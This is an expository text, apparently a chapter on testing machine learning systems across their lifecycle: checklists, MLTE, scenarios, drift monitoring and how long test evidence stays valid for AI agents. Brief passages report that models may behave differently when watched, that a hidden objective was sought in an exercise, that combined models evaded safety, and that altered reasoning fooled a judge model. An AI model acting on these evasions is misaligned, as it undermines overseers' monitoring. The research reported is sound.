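| **OpenAI's goblins, 2025–26** | Training | Ordinary evaluations | Reports from users and staff | Comparison of word frequencies between versions before release |
| **Ageing forecasting models** | After release, as conditions changed | Held-out test on data from the training period | Errors on later data | Training on older data and testing on newer data, before release |

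## Methods that build testing into every stage of development

Several groups have published methods for choosing tests before a system fails and spreading them across its lifecycle. The methods range from a scored checklist for engineers to long studies with people who don't work with the code.

### The ML Test Score

Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published the checklist in 2017 as *The ML Test Score*. One of them, D. Sculley, had earlier led the paper on entangled dependencies. That paper described many problems but offered few remedies. The checklist has 28 tests in four groups of seven.

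| Group | What the tests cover | One of the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Whether each input is useful, affordable, permitted and correctly computed | The team writes down which values each input can take, so that a program can reject an adult who is 50 feet tall |
| **Model** | Settings, ageing, fairness and results for separate groups | A better score on stored data goes with a better result for users, which the team checks by giving a few users a deliberately worsened model |
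| **Infrastructure** | Whether the team can repeat the training, test the whole pipeline and undo a release | A new model handles a small share of live requests before it handles them all |
| **Monitoring** | Changes in data, speed, age and quality after release | The training program and the live program compute the same values for the same inputs |

A team gets half a point for carrying out a test by hand and circulating the results, and a full point if a program runs the test repeatedly. It adds up the points in each group and takes the lowest total:

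Score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring).

Suppose the spam filter's developers score themselves.

| Group | Automated | By hand | Not done | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Model** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Infrastructure** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| **Monitoring** | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The average is 3, which Breck and colleagues would call "reasonably tested", but the score is 0.5, which in their scheme means the system may have serious holes in its reliability. Automating every data test would leave the score at 0.5. If the developers instead automate the comparison of training and live inputs and start checking the model's age by hand, the monitoring total and the score both rise to 2. That comparison would also reveal the fault in the filter's sender counts.

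Taking the minimum makes sense for lifecycle failures, because excellent data checks do nothing about a fault that begins in serving. Breck and colleagues accept that this can also discourage engineers, who may do a lot of good work without raising the score.

They interviewed 36 Google teams using the checklist. Each test was in place at 80% of the teams or fewer, though most tests were at least partly in place at half of them. Going through the checklist also uncovered problems. One team discovered that a thousand lines of untested code were producing its model's inputs. Another realised that it had no way of noticing if its worldwide service failed in a single country. A speech team had decided that its system couldn't be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked whether it worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team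 agreed that it should look into this.

Tests that cross stages were among the rarest. Few teams tested the full pipeline, and those that did often left out training. Breck and colleagues thought comparing training inputs with live inputs was perhaps the most important test, yet it was one of the least used. Some teams assumed that a larger service upstream would detect any fault in their data, but that service might have had different requirements and not checked what the smaller team needed.

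One weakness of the score is that teams earn points for running a test, whether or not the system passes it. Breck and colleagues tell teams to fix the problems they find, but a filter that fails an automated fairness check every night still gets the full point. Breck and colleagues also weight all tests equally because priorities differ between teams. A team could therefore earn 3 points for monitoring without measuring the quality of its live predictions. It could also complete the whole checklist without discussing what the system is for.

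### Six questions for a test plan

Turri and colleagues start from the system's purpose and propose six questions for a team to answer when it plans its tests. The table applies these questions to the bottling plant, where a camera and a model check for badly sealed bottles.

| Question | What it adds to the test plan | At the bottling plant |
|---|---|---|
| **What do you intend to test and learn?** | A purpose for each test, based on where the model is uncertain and what harm it could do | Separate tests for seals that human inspectors disagree about and for obviously broken ones |
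| **What logistical problems might you meet?** | The people, data and access that each test needs, and a note of what is out of scope | Time on the production line, and an account of how somebody chose the stored photographs |
| **What are the biggest risks?** | Threats in order of likelihood and harm, with the most testing for the worst | More effort on leaking bottles that reach shops than on good bottles thrown away |
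| **What do the metrics mean?** | A reason for each metric and threshold, in words that a manager can understand | "One bad seal in fifty gets through" instead of "recall is 0.98" |
| **How large and complex is the system?** | Tests under real load, with invalid inputs, and of the effects on other parts | Twenty bottles a second on the plant's own computer, including some blank photographs |
| **How will you look for bias and unintended behaviour?** | Separate results for different people or inputs, and a search for misleading clues in the data | Results for green and clear glass, and a comparison with the inspectors the system will replace |

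Asking the question about scale would have exposed the plant's timing problem if someone had taken it seriously enough to run the test. The question about logistics addresses silos most directly. Software developers can check that code runs without bugs, but Turri and colleagues think it may take specialists to interpret a rise in uncertainty after release or to judge how well people and the system work together. If those specialists can't get details of the training data, the team may have to change its structure or its documentation before testing can begin.

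Some of the answers will be guesses. Turri and colleagues acknowledge estimating how likely an AI system is to cause a loss remains an open problem, and they suggest asking experts to rank the threats when there are no figures. They also want the team to revisit the questions as needs change, and to keep a list of what it has tested thoroughly and what it hasn't.

The six questions provide no way to enforce the answers. A team could discuss all of them, agree that speed matters, and never write down how fast the model has to be.

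### From negotiation to report: MLTE

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is a process, with free software, for recording such answers and testing a model against them. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a joint project of the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University. According to Carnegie Mellon's slides *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024), model developers have no requirements to test against, and the software engineers who receive the model do not know how to test it.

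The 2023 process has five steps.

1. The developers and the people who will use the model agree on how to measure its accuracy and on a baseline it has to beat.
2. The developers train and test the model, as many times as necessary, until it beats the baseline. This is *internal model testing*.
3. Both sides meet again to agree on everything else the system needs from the model, such as speed, memory use, robustness or fairness.
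4. The developers test the model against those requirements, which is *system-dependent model testing*.
5. The software produces a report that sets each requirement beside the evidence for it.

In the fourth step, the team writes a *measurement* and a *validator* for each *property* it cares about. The measurement is code that produces a result, and the validator compares that result with an acceptable range. At the bottling plant, the property would be response time. The measurement would return 80 milliseconds on the plant's computer, the validator would require 50 or less, and the report would show a failure before anyone installed the model.

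Maffey and colleagues found that the ML Test Score lacks the link between requirement and result. The process still depends on somebody from the plant mentioning how fast the bottles move, which a meeting makes more likely but can't guarantee.

With the steps in their 2023 order, developers could spend months perfecting a model's accuracy and only then learn that it was too slow. In version 2.6.0 of MLTE, negotiation starts with matters such as where the model will run, and it continues throughout development. The two sides record their agreements on a Negotiation Card. The second step is now called *initial* model testing. A Test Catalog holds example tests that teams can reuse.

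If a model fails, the two sides may decide that the requirement was unrealistic and change it. This is sometimes the right decision, but it is also an easy way to pass, so a team should keep the old versions of its card so that anyone can see changes such as a limit raised from 50 to 90 milliseconds.

### A requirement precise enough to test

A requirement such as "The model should work everywhere in the garden" is too vague to test. MLTE now has teams rewrite such requirements as *quality attribute scenarios*, a format that software architects already used. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the format with an imaginary app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. One of its scenarios concerns fairness between parts of the garden.

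| Part of the scenario | In the example |
|---|---|
| **Source of the stimulus** | A visitor |
| **Stimulus** | A photograph of a flower |
| **Environment** | Normal operation |
| **Artifact** (the thing under test) | The flower recognition model |
| **Response** | The model identifies the flower, wherever in the garden the visitor took the picture |
| **Response measure** | At least 90% correct for each section of the garden |

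The scenario's stimulus and its source determine what test data to collect, in this case photographs grouped by section. The environment determines the conditions to reproduce, and the response measure is the pass mark. If the model is right on 95% of 800 rose photographs and 70% of 200 succulent photographs, its overall accuracy is 90%, but it fails the scenario because its accuracy on succulents is too low.

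In another scenario, the model runs on the cheap devices that the garden lends to visitors, where it may use at most 30% of the processor and 512 megabytes of memory.

A pass mark can be precise and still be badly chosen. In one scenario, the model should identify blurred photographs correctly as often as sharp ones, and the tester checks this with a test of statistical significance. The model presumably passes if the test finds no significant difference. Suppose it gets 45 of 50 sharp photographs right and 39 of 50 blurred ones. The gap of 12 percentage points is large, but with so few photographs it isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so the model passes. With 500 photographs of each kind and the same percentages, it fails. The model is therefore more likely to pass if the team collects less data. It would be better to set a margin, for example by requiring evidence that blur lowers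 accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points.

Blurring a photograph doesn't change which flower is in it, so the tester can reuse the original labels. *Metamorphic testing* needs no labels. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the tester picks a relation that should hold between outputs and looks for cases that break it. For example, turning a photograph slightly should not change the answer. A model that calls every flower a rose would pass this test, so the method finds some faults but can't show that the answers are right.

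### What the component team can test

International standards list many attributes that a team could write scenarios about, but an existing standard for AI systems mixes properties of the whole system with properties of the ML component. For example, someone who has only the model can't test *co-existence*, the ability to share a computer with other programs without harming them. They can test whether the model's memory use stays within a limit once the system's designers have set one.

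Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, tried to separate the component level from the system level. They took 163 attributes from three standards and two earlier studies and grouped the duplicates, which left 80 groups. Four team members, two from software engineering and two from data science, judged that 44 groups could be tested on the component and 10 could be tested only on the complete system. Forty of the 44 were also system attributes that place requirements on the component.

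After more merging and discussion, the 44 groups became 30 attributes in seven categories.

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour analysis** | 4 | Monitorability, testability |
| **Confidence** | 3 | Functional correctness, explainability |
| **Consistency** | 2 | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| **Continued operation** | 6 | Robustness, response time |
| **Maintenance and evolution** | 7 | Retrainability, portability |
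| **Responsible AI** | 6 | Fairness, health and safety risk |
| **Security and privacy** | 2 | Privacy, resistance to malicious use |

Accuracy is part of functional correctness, which is one of the 30 attributes. Scalability isn't on the list because Lewis and colleagues reasoned that it depends mostly on the servers and the design of the system, and that the component contributes through its speed and how easily a team can deploy more copies of it.

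The boundary is less clear than it looks in the final list. The four sorters agreed only moderately at first and settled their differences by discussion, and some of the classifications are debatable. The team that builds the seal detector can measure how often it misses cracked glass, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on what the plant does with the bottles afterwards. Testing "health and safety risk" on the component alone would bring back the assumption that a model's effects can be judged apart from its setting.

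Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025, asking which properties they usually tested or should test. Of the 128 answers, about 19% named predictive quality, meaning accuracy and related metrics. The next most common were inference quality, latency (the delay before an answer) and bias, at about 6% each. Most other properties came up once or twice.

Predictive quality was by far the most common answer, so Lewis and colleagues are fair to describe its dominance as overwhelming. They also take the result as confirmation that testing today concentrates on prediction, but four fifths of the answers named something else. The question also combined what people do with what they think they should do, so someone who never tests for bias could still have listed it. And because accuracy, recall and F1 all counted as predictive quality, one person could contribute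 several answers to that category.

The ratings of importance and difficulty are more useful for planning tests. Reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness were rated most important, and resistance to malicious use was rated hardest to test. Response time was rated among the five easiest, which suggests that failures like the bottling plant's persist for some reason other than technical difficulty.

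### People outside the development team

In MLTE, mostly developers, engineers and whoever is paying for the system negotiate. When a school buys a chatbot, teachers, pupils and parents also have concerns, some of which aren't about properties of the software. CIRCLE, the framework that Schwartz and colleagues illustrate with a classroom chatbot, starts with those concerns. It is named after its six stages: contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Each stage produces a document for the next one to use.

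*Contextualize* begins with workshops or interviews in which school leaders, teachers and the community say what they hope for and fear. Evaluators turn one of these concerns into a named idea, in this case over-reliance on the chatbot. In *identify*, they decide what evidence would show over-reliance and design the study. One possible sign is that teachers stop checking whether the chatbot's quizzes cover what pupils are supposed to learn.

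*Represent* is the trial, with teachers from different schools and with different amounts of experience. The participants receive training, give informed consent and learn how to report harm. Schwartz and colleagues also want trials to include people who don't use AI, because a system can affect them too. In *compare*, the evaluators compare transcripts and participants' own accounts with the results of automated tests on the same scenarios. *Learn* means discussing the findings with the people who raised the concern, in language they can use. *Extend* continues the study after release at the district, school, classroom and individual levels.

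Suppose teachers check 80% of the chatbot's quizzes in the first week and 35% in the twelfth. The decline might be harmless if the teachers have learned from experience that the quizzes are good. To find out whether it is, the evaluators could add a few flawed quizzes to the trial, count how many reach the pupils, and interview the teachers.

CIRCLE is the only proposal here that directly addresses the gap between a model's output and what people do with it. It also needs the most resources. Schwartz and colleagues say that it requires time, several kinds of expertise and formal protections for participants, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. They report no results from a trial of CIRCLE.

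### Evidence that the methods work

There is better evidence that the ML Test Score is used than that it helps. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) recommends it as a scorecard for reviews at the integration stage, and *SmartChoices* (2023) uses it to grade its own system. Neither paper shows whether a high score leads to fewer failures.

Maffey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had not yet evaluated MLTE empirically. By 2024, several teams in one organisation had adopted it because their models kept failing during integration and use. According to Brower-Sinning and colleagues, these teams reported that MLTE made data scientists think beyond accuracy and that the teams now found failures in testing instead of in production. These reports are encouraging, but the paper gives no count of failures before or after adoption, and Brower-Sinning and colleagues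 helped to develop the method.

The 2025 survey has a similar limitation. All 22 practitioners agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes helps detect more problems earlier. But 12 of them had also said that they were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them, so although the practitioners may be right, many of them can't have been speaking from experience.

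The most informative case is Booking.com, a travel company with hundreds of machine learning systems in service. Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe a two-year effort to assess and improve them all. The company scores each system on 25 attributes, including accuracy, monitoring, fairness and readable code. With a gap g of 0 if the system fully meets a requirement, 1 if it partly meets it and 2 if it doesn't,

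Quality = 100 × (1 − Σ g / (2 × 25)).

Scores rose steadily over the rollout, and fewer systems scored very badly. This shows that teams adopted the recommended practices, which the score measures, but not that users benefited. There was also no comparison group of teams that carried on as before. Systems with high scores kept their business value better than old ones with low scores. But teams with several machine learning specialists also got higher scores, and they might have had better systems anyway.

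The company's experiments are stronger evidence. Castelli and colleagues noticed that some systems had no schedule for retraining, so they randomly assigned users to the existing system or to a simple, cheap alternative. In most cases the alternative was *non-inferior*, meaning it was not worse by more than a small margin. All the existing systems had beaten simple alternatives when new. In a related exercise, the company tested old systems with no clear owner and removed dozens that people had believed to be valuable. Some business results improved when the simpler method replaced the old one.

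These experiments randomised users, so they are good evidence about each system. They support one practice, continuing to compare a system with a simple baseline after release, but provide little evidence about the other 24 attributes or the framework as a whole.

Castelli and colleagues also describe a failure that the framework might have shortened. One team had built a model that recommended departure airports, another used it, and a third maintained its data. When a data source failed, the model began recommending the most popular airport to everyone. A review found gaps in ownership, testing and monitoring. This is a plausible case for the framework, but the review came after the failure.

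None of these studies compares failure rates between teams that use a method and similar teams that don't. If 30% of models normally fail at integration and a method halved that, such a study would need about 120 projects with the method and 120 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations have that many projects, but a company like Booking.com could run the study fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which departments adopt the method first and counting failures while the others wait.

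Another approach is to learn from outcomes which practices matter. *ProdPilot* (2026) describes a system that checks whether software projects are ready for release. It uses data from 684 real deployments to estimate which recommended practices predict that a project will deploy. This replaces reviewers' opinions with observed outcomes. But a project can deploy successfully and still be useless, so the analysis would be more valuable if it measured which practices predict later failures.

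### Cost

The most common objection to all this testing is that it takes too long, and professional testers partly agree. In *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, Gaydon and Barrett (2026) admit on behalf of the US Army's test command that its testing "costs too much and takes too long". The command is replacing its sequence of separate contractor, developmental and operational tests with evaluation during development. Its evaluators now aim to share first results within seven days of an event and a full report within 60. The article covers military equipment in general and describes a plan more than a proven saving. The US Department of Defense (2025) also wants testers of AI systems involved early, because development is iterative and frequent changes make it hard to generalise from any one test.

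Turri and colleagues' reply, that late fixes take longer than testing, is often true, but it doesn't justify every test. A test is worth running if

cost of the test < p × d × L,

where p is the chance that the fault exists, d is the chance that the test reveals it, and L is the loss avoided by finding it early. Suppose it takes the bottling plant 4 hours of staff time to try the real model on the real line. If there is a 10% chance of a timing fault, the trial is sure to reveal it, and finding it after launch would cost 200 hours, the trial saves 20 hours on average and is clearly worthwhile. A study of the workers in the style of CIRCLE might take 600 hours. If it could prevent at most a 5% chance of losing 1,000 hours, the plant should skip it. A school district choosing a chatbot for 50,000 pupils could reasonably decide the opposite.

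Booking.com applies a rough version of this reasoning by requiring less of experimental systems than of critical ones. It counts a system as critical if, for example, more than four teams or products depend on it or it brings in over 1% of yearly revenue. Those criteria suit a travel company, but a hospital would also have to consider how much harm a system could do, since an error by a rarely used model that earns nothing could still kill a patient.

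Shared tools also make testing easier. In Breck and colleagues' interviews, teams that tried new models on a little live traffic first usually did so because their release software made it easy. A team without such software found it so painful the first time that it vowed never to do it again. Google had a standard platform for building machine learning pipelines, and Breck and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical system using it as recommended would already count as reasonably tested.

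### Checklists that become targets

A team under pressure to raise its score can do so without improving its system, an example of Goodhart's law. Booking.com expects tests to cover at least 80% of a system's code for full marks, but an engineer can reach 80% with tests that run the code and never check its results. The company also sends department heads a monthly report comparing their systems with the company average. Castelli and colleagues welcome the report's role as an implicit leaderboard because it motivates teams to improve, but it also motivates them to look better than they are.

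Staff at Booking.com objected that some thresholds were arbitrary. Castelli and colleagues responded by basing the thresholds on accepted industry practice or on the range of values among the company's own systems. The second basis is weak because, if most of a company's systems are badly tested, a system can be better tested than most of them and still be badly tested.

Still, this is a reason for managers to use a checklist carefully rather than do without one. The Google team that found a thousand lines of untested code had nothing to gain by hiding them from the interviewers, but it might have hidden them if its bonus had depended on the score. A company can limit the damage by having someone from another team inspect a random sample of the tests, and by checking every year whether systems with high scores fail less often. If they don't, the company should change the checklist.

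### Trading one property against another

Critics of "holistic" testing have a good point that a longer list of properties makes it harder to choose a model. Suppose the botanical garden has two models, one that is more accurate and one that uses less memory. It could compare them on thirty properties and still have no way to decide between them.

An overall score is a poor solution. Under Booking.com's formula, a system loses 4 points if nobody has checked it for unfair bias and 4 points if its code is unreadable, so tidying the code would make up for skipping the check. The company partly avoids this with its five maturity levels. A system can't reach a level until it meets certain requirements, however high its total, and every level requires the bias check.

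With thresholds like those in the scenarios, the team can use a more defensible rule, which is to reject every model that misses a threshold and then pick the best of the rest on whichever property matters most. Suppose model A is 94% accurate in its worst section of the garden but needs 700 megabytes, and model B is 91% accurate and needs 450. If the thresholds are at least 90% accuracy and at most 512 megabytes, the team should choose B. The rule can be crude, because it would also reject a model that reached 89.9% and used hardly any memory. If the team knew what each mistake and each megabyte cost, it could add up the costs instead, as the military could with its vehicle detectors.

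When no model passes, the garden has to buy better devices, accept more mistakes or give up the app. Brower-Sinning and colleagues expect scenarios to reveal such conflicts early, while the developers can still change the design. The methods can't determine which option is best, because that depends on how much the garden values helping a visitor identify a cactus correctly. But the garden can set its thresholds before it sees any results. If it waits until afterwards, the people who prefer model A will probably decide that 700 megabytes is acceptable so that their model passes.

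## Monitoring after release and how long test evidence stays valid

Suppose the botanical garden tested model B in April, using the flowers then in bloom and the devices it owned. By September, dahlias have replaced the tulips, and an automatic update has changed how the devices process colour. The garden still has a report that the model passed, but the test didn't cover the dahlias or the update.

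*Evidence currency* is the assumption that a past test result still holds for the system now in service. According to Richard and colleagues, organisations usually rely on a result until somebody declares a change to the system, which triggers a new test. Nobody at the garden declared a change, because the update installed automatically and a change of season isn't a change to the system.

### Two ways for a result to go out of date

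Let s₀ be the system the garden tested in April and s₁ the one it runs in September, and let D₀ and D₁ be the flowers that visitors photograph in those months. If R is the error rate, the change since the test is

R(s₁, D₁) − R(s₀, D₀) = [R(s₁, D₁) − R(s₀, D₁)] + [R(s₀, D₁) − R(s₀, D₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of changes to the system, and the second is that of changes in the world. Suppose the app got 6% of flowers wrong in April and gets 16% wrong in September. A spare device that still has the April software gets 9% of the September flowers wrong. Changes to the system then account for 7 of the 10 percentage points and the season for 3, so the garden should deal with the colour processing before it collects more pictures of dahlias.

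Many teams do something easier and rerun the stored test on the current system. This is useful for checking a new version of the model, but the photographs were all taken in April, so the rerun can't show the effect of the season. Here it would also miss the colour fault, because the old software had already processed the stored photographs. If nobody has changed the model, the rerun will normally return the same score, however badly the app is working for visitors.

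### How often to test

A team can test once before release, at regular intervals, or almost continuously. If a fault lasts L days and the team tests every T days, the chance that at least one test happens during the fault is L/T, or 1 if L is longer than T. The table uses an eight-day fault, about as long as Claude's corrupted output lasted in 2025.

| Schedule | Chance of a test during an eight-day fault | Average wait for a test if the fault is permanent |
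|---|---|---|
| **Once, before release** | 0 | No test ever comes |
| **Every three months** | 9% | 45 days |
| **Every month** | 27% | 15 days |
| **Every week** | 100% | 3.5 days |
| **Every day** | 100% | Half a day |

These are upper limits on detection, because a test may run during a fault and still miss it.

The gap between test results and users' experience is widest when a company updates a system more often than it tests it. Suppose a company releases a new version every week and tests the current one every three months. Each version has a 2% chance of introducing a fault, which the next version fixes. Over a year, the company releases 52 versions and tests four. Users can expect about one faulty week, but there is a 92% chance that all four tested versions are sound, in which case the company could truthfully report clean results for the year.

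Testing every version before release would solve that problem, but it would not help with a system that stays the same while the world changes, as the ageing forecasting models did. The company therefore needs one set of tests to run for each update and another to run on a regular schedule with fresh data. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that AI developers' safety policies commonly specify when and how often to run evaluations, with some during training, some before deployment and some after.

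Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise about 18 a year, and staff will soon stop investigating them. If the team sets the alarm threshold at three standard deviations from normal, it will get about one false alarm a year. But with 1,000 labelled emails a day and a normal accuracy of 94%, measured accuracy then has to fall by more than 2.2 percentage points to raise the alarm. Pooling a week's results reduces this to about 0.9 points but delays the warning.

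A monitor can also miss a gradual decline if its baseline keeps moving. If accuracy falls by half a point every month and the alarm goes off only when it is 2 points below the previous month's, the alarm will never sound, although the system loses 6 points in a year. Richard and colleagues warn of this weakness in monitors that keep updating their own baseline, and recommend pairing them with a fixed reference.

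### Drift alarms

Measuring accuracy takes correct answers, which somebody has to supply. Drift detection avoids this by comparing the inputs a system receives now with the ones its developers tested it on. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). The team sorts inputs into bins, such as age groups, and compares the share in each bin at the time of the test, p, with the share now, q:

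PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p).

Every term is zero or positive, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign. When the users of the song streaming service shift from 95% older people and 5% teenagers to 60% and 40%, the index is

(0.60 − 0.95) ln(0.60/0.95) + (0.40 − 0.05) ln(0.40/0.05) ≈ 0.16 + 0.73 = 0.89.

By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change, so 0.89 would set off an alarm.

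The index doesn't measure errors, so the alarm would go off at the same point even if the service recognised teenagers' speech well. The alarm can also come too late. When teenagers make a fifth of the requests and overall accuracy has fallen to 90%, the index is only 0.23. A team that knows which groups the model handles badly should base its alarm on those groups' share of the requests rather than on a general rule.

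The index also can't detect a change in the correct answers. Suppose a weekly newsletter makes up 5% of a company's mail, staff have always welcomed it, and management now bans it as advertising. The same emails arrive in the same proportions, so the index is zero. But the spam filter still delivers the newsletter, so its accuracy falls from 94% to 89%.

The index can even miss a change in the inputs if the team computes it separately for each input variable. Suppose half of all emails contain an invoice and half come from unknown senders. Last year every invoice came from a known sender, and this year every invoice comes from an unknown one. Both shares are still 50%, so both indices are zero, even though the filter now receives combinations of content and sender that were absent from its test.

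Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten bins, 100 recent inputs and a large reference set, the index averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 recent inputs, it averages about 0.001. The usual thresholds ignore sample size, so a team with little traffic will get false alarms.

### Late, missing and misleading labels

Drift alarms can help a team decide where to look, but the team still needs correct answers, or labels, to know whether the system has got worse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the shortage of labels among the main barriers to monitoring. It quotes researchers who describe labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

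A bank that makes three-year loans may wait three years to learn whether a borrower repays in full. By then it may have replaced its loan-approval model several times. It also can't tell how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Lending to a small random sample of them would let it estimate this, but some of those loans would fail.

Acting on a prediction can also change the label. If a sepsis alarm leads a nurse to start treatment early and the patient stays well, the hospital's records may show an alarm with no sepsis, which looks like a false positive. The model's measured predictive value could therefore fall as it helps save more lives. A participant in NIST's workshops raised the general problem, asking how to monitor drift when monitoring and intervention are closely linked.

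Users' reports are easy to collect but unrepresentative. Another participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. The most dependable remedy is for people to label a small random sample. Labeling 200 emails a week gives a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points on an accuracy of 94%, and pooling four weeks of labels reduces it to about 1.6. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline within a month, if a competent person can judge the right answer from the email itself.

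### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Functionality** | Does the system still work as intended? | Nobody has agreed on baselines and thresholds |
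| **Operational** | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| **Human factors** | How do people and the system interact? | Little is known about how users change their behaviour |
| **Security** | Can attackers exploit or misuse it? | A model may behave differently when it is watched |
| **Compliance** | Does it follow laws and rules? | The rules keep changing and vary between countries |
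| **Large-scale impacts** | What are its wider effects? | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in each case |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. This fits the concern that accuracy scores don't measure what people do with a model's answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because it depends on who attended and which papers the team chose. Most of the report's evidence consists of anonymous remarks and excerpts from papers, so it identifies difficulties but doesn't measure how common they are.

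The developer of a large model often doesn't know how people use it unless the company that built a product on it shares that information, and privacy promises to customers can prevent this. Rao and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A lack of information that limits testing before release can therefore also hamper monitoring afterwards.

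One participant found it unclear what organisations plan to do when a monitor detects an anomaly. An alert does not protect users if nobody is responsible for it and there is no agreed response. The report leaves open how often it is best to monitor.

### Why agents make test results age faster

Richard and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind established test methods and asked whether they hold for AI agents in military command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices, such as particular metrics, protocols or required procedures. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions.

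| Assumption | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|
| **Behaviour has known limits** | It combines permitted actions in ways nobody listed |
| **Testers can specify the inputs** | It chooses which sources to consult |
| **Connections to other systems are fixed** | It gains new tools and partner agents after release |
| **Trials are repeatable** | An early difference alters every later step |
| **Evidence stays current** | Its memory changes while its version number doesn't |
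| **The objective is fixed** | It reorders its priorities as circumstances change |
| **Parts predict the whole** | Agents pass each other messages that no tester has seen |
| **A person can supervise it** | It acts faster than anyone can check |

*Repeatability* matters because testers estimate reliability from repeated trials, which they usually treat as independent. An agent that remembers earlier trials may repeat an earlier mistake. If any two of n trials have correlation ρ, they carry only as much information about average performance as

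n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 trials and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about nine. A tester who overlooked this would report a margin of error less than a third of its true size. Clearing the agent's memory before each trial restores independence, but the results then describe an agent with no memory, which isn't the one in service.

Organisations usually protect the *currency* of test evidence by freezing the version they tested, but this doesn't account for changes in what the system remembers. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that tracks ship movements and passes its picture from one watch to the next. The picture mixes sensor records with the agent's own inferences, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. After some weeks, these inferences affect how the agent interprets new data. No rule requires a new test, because the software is identical to the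 tested version. The navy could wipe the agent's memory at every handover, but it would lose the continuity it uses the agent to provide.

*Composition* fails much as the bottling plant does, except that there may be no fixed specification to correct. In another of the paper's scenarios, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for the same operation. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three make different assumptions about where the forces will be. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time. The experiment shows that safety results for two models need not carry over to the pair, although it involved a deliberate attack rather than an ordinary team of agents.

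Testing the whole system is hard because results vary from run to run. Of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven reported effects smaller than that variation. A team has to measure the variation first, by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory.

One proposal for monitoring agents already in service is to keep a *frozen twin*, a copy of the system exactly as it was when tested, including its original memory. The organisation regularly gives the twin a sample of the inputs that the live agent receives. If their responses differ by more than the usual variation, something the live agent has accumulated is probably responsible. If both make more mistakes than before, the conditions have changed. An agent that has learned something useful should also differ from its copy, so someone has to judge which response is better when the two disagree.

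Using a second language model as the judge is cheap enough to do continuously, but Richard and colleagues urge caution. They cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false positive rate by up to 90%.

The study relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and informal practice seldom appears in manuals. The researchers found their dozen interviewees through their own contacts. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and inferred the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and methods. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in command and control. The study excludes ordinary classifiers and chatbots that keep no memory between questions, for which freezing a version still keeps much of the old test evidence valid.

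### Assurance cases and expiry conditions

Richard and colleagues propose using an *assurance case* to state explicitly why a test result should count. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers observed, and the argument is the reasoning for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in service. An MLTE report already lists requirements alongside evidence. The written argument is most often missing, and Richard and colleagues consider it the weak point in assurance cases for agents.

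At the botanical garden, the claim is that the app correctly identifies at least 90% of flowers in every section, and the evidence is April's test. The argument connecting them would have to be that visitors photograph the same flowers, with the same devices, as the staff did in April. Writing this argument down makes its weakness obvious, even though there is nothing wrong with the test itself.

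Writing the argument also shows which claims are too broad. Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a general claim that a military agent will behave acceptably. They think that as the methods mature, they may support narrower claims: that the agent stays within a defined role, that a program blocks certain actions before they happen, or that the agent's results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount.

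Where testers can't remove the remaining uncertainty, Richard and colleagues want evidence to have defined expiry conditions and a named owner. Usually, a result counts until somebody objects. The garden might instead state that its April result is valid until 30 June, until the device software changes, or until accuracy on a monthly sample of labelled photographs falls below 88%, whichever comes first. The head of visitor services would then have to order a new test or withdraw the app.

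One rough way to choose a retest date is to look at how often earlier retests gave a materially different answer. If important changes occur at random, on average once every m months, the chance that none has occurred after t months is e^(−t/m). To keep that chance above 90%, a team whose system changes materially about once a year would need to retest within roughly five weeks, and one whose system changes every five years within about six months. A new system has no such history, so its first retest dates will be guesses. A related question is how much change in behaviour should trigger a new test. Richard and colleagues consider this one of the main unsolved problems, though they see the largest gap in how to show that people can supervise agents.

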